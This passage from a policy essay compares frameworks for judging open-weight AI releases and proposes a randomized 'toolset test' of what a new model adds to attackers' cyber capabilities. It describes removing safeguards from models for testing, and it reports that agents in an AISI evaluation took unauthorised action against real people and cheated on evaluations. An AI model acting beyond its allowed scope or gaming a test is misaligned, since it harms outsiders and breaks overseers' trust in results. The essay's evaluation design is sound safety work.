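The Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to compare them. This could stop committed companies from undercutting one another on safety, but it would not keep risk constant. If safeguards always stop 90% of attempts, and new models double the success rate of the remaining 10%, the harm still doubles.

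The proposal also leaves open which developers set the industry's baseline. Almost any open-weight release would fall short of a baseline set by closed services, because users can remove its safeguards, but almost any would meet one set by other open-weight models.

### US policy since the NTIA report

NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended in 2024 that the government monitor open-weight models to inform later assessments and possible action. It said their effects were hard to predict and their marginal risks extremely difficult to quantify. It suggested tracking the capabilities of leading closed models as one warning sign, since open-weight models would probably match them within months or years.

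This approach treats closed models as a forecast rather than a baseline to subtract. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability, the question is how to prepare for an open-weight version, whether or not attackers can already use the closed one. The approach gives governments some warning, but open-weight models now trail closed ones by only about 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity. A government that starts drafting a restriction when it sees the warning may finish after the weights are public.

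The executive order behind NTIA's report covered only models with at least 10 billion parameters, and NTIA acknowledged that many capable open models were smaller. That cutoff would miss many of the small Hugging Face models without refusals.

President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. That July, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable US framework specifically for open-weight models, only voluntary guidance, and noted growing support in the White House for American leadership in open-weight AI. CAISI has since done some of the monitoring that NTIA wanted by testing GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 against closed models. But when the Commerce Department restricted access to two models in June 2026, both were closed (Mythos 5 and Fable 5). Export controls on chips affect who can run or train open-weight models, but they don't set a baseline for deciding whether someone should publish one.

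### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary but helps developers comply with the binding AI Act. Özcan and colleagues explain that the Code recommends core safety measures before release for both open and closed models. Because developers can't easily monitor open-weight models after release, the Code emphasises documentation, pre-release safeguards and warnings to those who build on the model.

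The Code separates safety mitigations, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, from security mitigations, which protect the model's weights from theft. According to Williams and colleagues, the Code appears to let developers compare their models with open models when they assess security risks. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether developers may do the same for safety risks, and say the AI Act is ambiguous too.

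The Code's clearer permission can help a closed developer argue that it needs less protection against theft because similar weights are already public. It is of little use to a developer deciding whether to publish its weights, because publishing gives them away. That developer needs to know whether existing models can justify weaker safety mitigations, which the Code leaves unclear.

The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under the Code, developers of open models that pose this risk still have to evaluate them, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents (Tse and colleagues). So even if a comparison with existing models could excuse a developer from some safeguards, the developer would still have to test the model.

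### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Chinese rules give little guidance on baselines. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that China's measures on generative AI cover both open and closed models but focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues, from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, deals more specifically with open weights than any of the documents above. It is voluntary, and it leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse.

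It scales scrutiny to a model's position relative to the best closed models:

| Position of the open-weight release | Recommended scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Above the closed frontier | The most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| Level with it | Standardised tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below it | Simplified tests and self-governance by developers and the community |

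The choice of test can change this classification. GLM-5.3 matched the best public closed models at finding known software flaws but scored more than 20 points below them on ExploitBench, so Z.ai could have placed it in the middle row or the bottom one.

Ratings on a relative scale can also stay the same while the danger grows. Suppose the best closed model scores 60, 80 and 100 in three successive years, and the best open-weight model is always 20 points behind, at 40, 60 and 80. Each open-weight release gets the same light treatment, although the third scores 20 points higher than the best closed model did in the first year.

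Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends have changed the appropriate threshold for release, though they don't say how often or who should check. They also keep absolute limits, sorting models into green, yellow and red zones by their remaining risk. Green models can be released with ordinary precautions, and yellow ones need a restricted or staged release. If a model crosses a red line, such as one for biological threats, the developer should suspend the release, however far ahead the closed models are.

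These limits depend on what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will use it, and how well society can withstand the harm. Better defences can therefore make a previously unacceptable release acceptable. This is reasonable if the defences are already in place, but a developer could be too optimistic about them.

### The European transport rule

European transport regulation makes a much stricter comparison, called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The company clauses on competitors also use existing systems as a baseline, but they can allow safety to get worse, which GAMAB prevents. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

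A literal version for open-weight models would be very strict. GLM-5.3 was much better at building exploits than any earlier open-weight model in Z.ai's tests, so it would have failed unless better defences had offset this. Developers could still publish models that were cheaper, faster or better at harmless tasks.

The analogy with trains fails in several ways. A new train usually replaces an old one, so if it is equally safe and carries the same number of passengers, the total risk stays the same. Older open-weight models stay in circulation when a new one is released, so the total risk can rise even if the new model is as safe as a rival's.

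Regulators have also had decades of accident records to help them decide that existing railways are safe enough. Nobody has made that decision about today's open-weight models, so a new model isn't acceptable just because it is no more dangerous than they are. And past accidents predict how trains will fail better than past misuse predicts what attackers will do, because attackers change their methods.

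Finally, a developer of open-weight models needs a wider margin for error than the transport rule provides. A railway operator that gets the comparison wrong can take the new train out of service, but a developer can't recall weights it has published.

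## How could an attacker's whole set of tools be tested?

Most of these rules require comparing a release with what attackers can already do, so someone has to measure what attackers achieve with all their tools together. Most tests run one model at a time, which Jones and colleagues called inadequate because attackers can combine models. Ziosi and colleagues think methods for anticipating misuse are immature, particularly where a model's abilities depend on the tools and systems around it.

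A toolset test would give similar attackers different sets of tools, add the new release M to half of those sets, and compare how often each group completes the same harmless task. Researchers already use most of the methods this requires, but usually for other purposes.

### The attacker, the task and the tools

The assessor should describe the attacker before running any tests. Otherwise, the assessor could look at the results and then choose the attacker for whom M adds least. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes six attributes for this description and compares writing it in advance to publishing an analysis plan before a medical trial. The invented profile below roughly matches a skilled developer in the four tiers that Tse and colleagues propose.

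| Attribute | Invented example | What it determines in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Can fine-tune models with public tools | Which modified models to include |
| Prior domain knowledge | No professional security experience | Who can take part |
| Organisational capacity | Two people | Whether participants work alone or in teams |
| Operational infrastructure | One rented server | Which open models the attacker can run |
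| Financial capacity | $1,000 | The spending limit for each attempt |
| Time horizon | One week | The time limit for each attempt |

In a human trial, participants must fit the profile. For their biology plans, Gupta and colleagues accepted people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the field.

The tasks should be safe stand-ins for the real ones, such as growing a harmless virus or attacking a cyber range (a simulated computer network built for testing). They should also vary in difficulty. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, describe a trial in which 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, half of them with AI. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI, so those attacks revealed little about what AI adds. A test should also include several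 routes to the same goal, because a model that doesn't help with one route may help with another.

Finally, the assessor lists the tools this attacker can reach. "Access to closed models" is too vague an entry because it doesn't specify which safeguards are on. The models in the trial by Hong and colleagues had no safety classifiers switched on, while half of the AI users in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues met refusals. Of the users who met refusals, 40% had to follow up at least three times. A toolset test should use the public version of each closed model, with its safeguards. Testing a version without safeguards can show the most an attacker could get from the model, but researchers should report that result separately.

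### Six groups and how to read them

The basic design has three toolsets, each with and without M, and researchers assign participants to the six groups at random.

| Toolset (invented figures) | Success without M | Success with M | What M adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 3% | 10% | 7 points |
| Search and existing open models | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Search, existing open models and usable closed models | 16% | 25% | 9 points |

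Each row gives the effect of the release under one baseline, and the differences between rows show how M interacts with the other tools. M adds 2 points less for attackers who have existing open models, so it partly replaces them. It adds 4 points more once attackers also have closed models, so M and the closed models are complements. A developer that tested only the middle row's baseline would report the smallest of the three effects.

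Two more groups, given search and closed models but no older open models, would show how M works with closed models alone. Few attackers are in that position, since anyone who can download M can usually download older open models too.

Researchers should record time and cost as well as success. A cheap model that rarely succeeds may still be the better choice for an attacker who can try repeatedly. At $85 per attempt and a 10% success rate, the average cost per success is $850, compared with about $60 at $1.19 per attempt and a 2% success rate.

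Time is harder to compare fairly. Aguirre and colleagues found that, among novices who completed a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times as fast, though the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing only the people who finish can mislead, because AI may help some slower people finish who would otherwise have failed. Reporting the share of each group that has succeeded by each hour avoids this problem.

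Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, recommend reporting results as differences from each declared baseline. They rank one system above another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. By that rule, if M makes attackers more successful but slower, researchers should report both results rather than combine them into a single score. Their framework covers AI systems that replace an existing process, whereas an open-weight release usually adds to the tools people already have.

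Automated tests are cheaper than human trials, but they can't supply the search-only group. An automated attacker does nothing without a model, so everything M can do would count as its contribution, including what a person could have done with a search engine. The two groups in the first row therefore need people. In the other four, AI agents can stand in for attackers, with the most suitable model in each toolset directing the rest. Researchers shouldn't then calculate an interaction between the human and automated rows, because the difference could come from whether a person or an AI agent was using the tools.

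The search-only group also provides a human baseline for the automated runs. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines in AI evaluations and found that the methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models. They provide a checklist for designing and reporting such baselines. In a toolset test, people and AI agents would at least need the same task, scoring and time limit.

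### Giving every model the same chance

In its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the new model but not its open rivals. A toolset test should put the same effort into every model an attacker could modify. That effort includes removing refusals, fine-tuning, writing good instructions and providing software tools. Some developers also let customers fine-tune closed models through a hosted service, and Tse and colleagues note that this can override the models' safeguards. Researchers should use such a service if the attacker could. For other closed models, they can put equal effort into prompting.

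Every group also needs the same budget, large enough not to hide what the models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on computing changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the best models appear to improve. The Decoder reported that larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25% and that newer models benefited most. A tight limit would therefore hold M back more than the older models in the baseline and understate what M adds.

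METR (2026) considers a raw score adequate if extra spending hardly changes it. If spending changes the score a lot, the measure has to account for it. A toolset test could do this by reporting success at several budgets, such as $10, $100 and $1,000.

The same number of tokens costs far more with some models than with others. A run of 100 million tokens on AISI's 32-step cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed about 76% of the time. Limits on money and time reflect an attacker's real constraints more closely than a limit on tokens does.

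### How many trials it takes

Suppose the true success rates are 10% without M and 15% with it, as in the middle row above. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none (the 5% level). The standard formula then gives the number of trials in each group:

**n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.125 × 0.875) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85)]² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 686**

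The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The 0.125 is the average of the two success rates. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between these rates, detecting a small effect requires far more trials than detecting a large one.

| Success without and with M | Trials per group at the 5% level | Trials per group at the 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|
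| 10% and 30% | 62 | 105 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 | 338 |
| 10% and 15% | 686 | 1,164 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,841 | 6,516 |

The last column uses the stricter standard that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets for new claims about cause and effect. That standard suits a claim that a release is dangerous better than a claim that it is safe, because it makes a result of "no significant difference" more likely. A developer could appear to show that a model adds nothing by running too few trials. Reporting the range of effects compatible with the data makes a shortage of trials harder to hide.

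Measuring an interaction takes even larger groups, because it is a difference between two differences. With 686 trials per group, the 4-point interaction between M and the closed models would have a 95% interval from about −1.5 to 9.5 points. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 2,650 trials per group. A test large enough to measure what M adds to each toolset may therefore be too small to establish that M complements any other tool.

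Automated tests with this many runs are practical. At AISI's prices, 686 full-length runs would cost about $58,000 with Opus 4.6, $32,000 with GLM-5.2 and $800 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even at $85 a run, the four automated groups would cost about $233,000 in total, not counting staff and the work of building the tasks.

Samples this large are much harder to reach with human participants, since six groups of 686 would need 4,116 people. The Active Site trial cost about $12,400 per participant, so a laboratory trial of that size would cost about $51 million. The interviews in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discussed 16 studies. Only three had more than 1,000 participants, and the median was 110. If only the two search groups used people, and M raised their success rate from 3% to 10%, 194 people per group would be enough, which is still more than twice the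 size of the groups at Active Site.

Researchers can run fewer automated trials by stopping early where the results are already clear. *Knowing When to Stop* describes a method that removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in nine validation settings without changing the overall conclusions. The reduction may be smaller in a toolset test, because the method stops less readily when successes are rare.

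Repeated runs also can't replace a variety of tasks. If all 686 runs attack the same simulated network, they show how often a toolset defeats that network but not how well it would do on others. Spreading the runs over many networks, such as the 1,148 in RangeFactory, would give a more general result.

### What existing tests supply

Cyber ranges are the most useful starting point because they are harmless, researchers can reset them after each run, and their numbered steps show how far an attacker got before failing. AISI's 32-step range has about 20 machines across four connected networks, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

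The British and American institutes have already used this range together to test Kimi K3, a few days before Moonshot planned to publish its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the most capable closed models did so six or seven times in ten.

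The institutes published these results before the weights came out, early enough to influence the release. But one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. The institutes tested each model alone, so the results don't show what Kimi K3 added for an attacker who already had GLM-5.2. They also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, as CAISI had when it tested GLM-5.2.

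Some human trials have let participants use several models at once. In Active Site's trial, participants could use models from three companies, which is closer to how a real attacker would work. However, everyone in the AI group had the same selection, so the trial can't show what any one model added. Giving only half of that group an additional open-weight model would have made the trial a toolset test.

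RAND's cyberattack challenges show the value of repeating a test. In 2025, participants had up to eight hours and could use chatbots, but they almost never solved the harder challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The repeat used newer models and also largely removed the human participants, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Rerunning the 2025 models as agents would have helped to separate the two effects.

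Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time and money by building on progress that a different model had left behind. A toolset test should allow this within a single attempt, because real attackers can pass work from one model to another. Between attempts, researchers should reset the network, or leftover progress will make later attempts look more successful than they were.

### A reference toolset that stays fixed

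The six groups show what one release adds. To track the total, researchers could also rerun a fixed reference toolset every six months alongside the tools attackers have by then. The reference toolset could consist of a few named open-weight models, the software that runs them and a saved collection of web pages. Open weights suit this because, as AISI notes, providers can't change or withdraw them. Closed models belong only in the current toolset, since a developer may retire them before the next round.

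Suppose the newest release adds 3 points in each of three rounds.

| Round (invented figures) | Reference toolset | Current tools without the newest release | Current tools with it | Lead over the reference toolset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% | 13% | 3 points |
| Second | 11% | 17% | 20% | 9 points |
| Third | 12% | 24% | 27% | 15 points |

An assessor who looked only at the newest release would report a 3-point increase every time. The last column shows that by the third round, newer tools have put attackers 15 points ahead of the reference toolset. The reference toolset has also improved by 2 points, because researchers have learned to get more out of the old models, as attackers can too. The attackers' success rate has therefore risen by 17 points, from 10% at the start to 27%.

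Researchers should run the reference toolset both with its original instructions and with the best current methods, so that that 2-point gain is visible. If the score with the original instructions changes by more than chance would explain, something in the test has changed by accident.

The tasks have to stay the same too, but models eventually solve them. By July 2026, four public closed models had completed AISI's 32-step range. Claude Mythos Preview had also completed a second range, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts (Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). The first round should therefore include some tasks that no toolset can complete yet. When researchers replace a task, they can run both the old and new versions for one round to link the scores. They should also keep the tasks private so that developers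 can't train on them.

Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders who detect and respond to attacks. Such tests would be more realistic, but their results would depend on the defenders' skill, which is hard to keep constant. Automated defenders could solve this problem if researchers froze them along with the reference toolset.

Human trials don't work well when they have to be repeated regularly. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that the same people would perform differently six months later because they would know more about using language models. Recruiting new people doesn't help, since they will also have learned from everyday use. The reference toolset is therefore most useful in automated tests, with an occasional human trial to check whether people see similar gains.

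### Too many combinations, changing services and dangerous results

Twenty tools can form more than a million combinations, far too many to test separately. Researchers can instead compare two groups of attackers, one with M and one without, and let both choose freely from the other tools. If the attackers discover that M works well with another tool, the gain will appear in the result. The comparison won't show which combination produced the gain, and it will miss combinations that nobody tried. A short round of exploratory runs beforehand could find promising ones.

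Closed services are harder to test because they can change during a study. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing far more requests while the researcher's team was designing its study. If the team had run one group before the change and another after it, the comparison would have been useless. Running all the groups over the same weeks, in random order, spreads any change evenly across them. Developers could also guarantee researchers a fixed version for the length of a study, though ordinary attackers would not have one.

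The test itself can cause harm. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since tightened the security of its test environment and says work remains. Tests of a whole set of tools are especially hard to isolate because attackers need web search and outside model services. A saved copy of the web and a relay that connects only to approved services would remove most of the need for open internet access, but would make the test somewhat less realistic.

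AISI also found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so researchers need to check how a model succeeded before counting the result. A combined toolset gives the model more ways to cheat, such as using a search tool to look up the answer.

Detailed results could show attackers which models to combine and how. Researchers can publish what M adds under each baseline, with the uncertainty and the total cost, and share the details of successful combinations only with developers and defenders. Outsiders could not check everything under this arrangement, which is a good reason for a second institute to see the full records.

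### Who should run and pay for it?

Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI are the best candidates to run shared tests. They already build cyber ranges, have tested closed models without their safeguards, and can keep dangerous results private. Developers and their competitors have a stake in the result, and so do governments when they test another country's models. Institutes in more than one country should therefore be able to repeat a test.

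Institutes that work together should each run the whole test instead of dividing the groups between them. If one institute ran the groups with M and another ran those without it, a difference in their software could look like an effect of the release. After joint tests with other institutes, AISI reported that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

Sharing a test would also make it cheaper. Once a developer has published M, the group with every tool including M becomes the baseline for the next release. If the closed services haven't changed much, the institute needs only one new group, whose runs would cost about $58,000 at AISI's highest price. The researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues saw "huge economies of scale" in shared tasks and suggested that several organisations could contribute them.

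Developers could pay for the runs on their own releases, while governments pay for the tasks and the reference toolset, because everyone benefits from those. The institute would have to choose the tasks, set the budgets and publish the results regardless of the outcome. A flat fee would be trivial for Meta but could discourage a university from publishing a model. It could avoid this by charging larger developers more and using a small, cheap set of runs to identify which releases need a full test.
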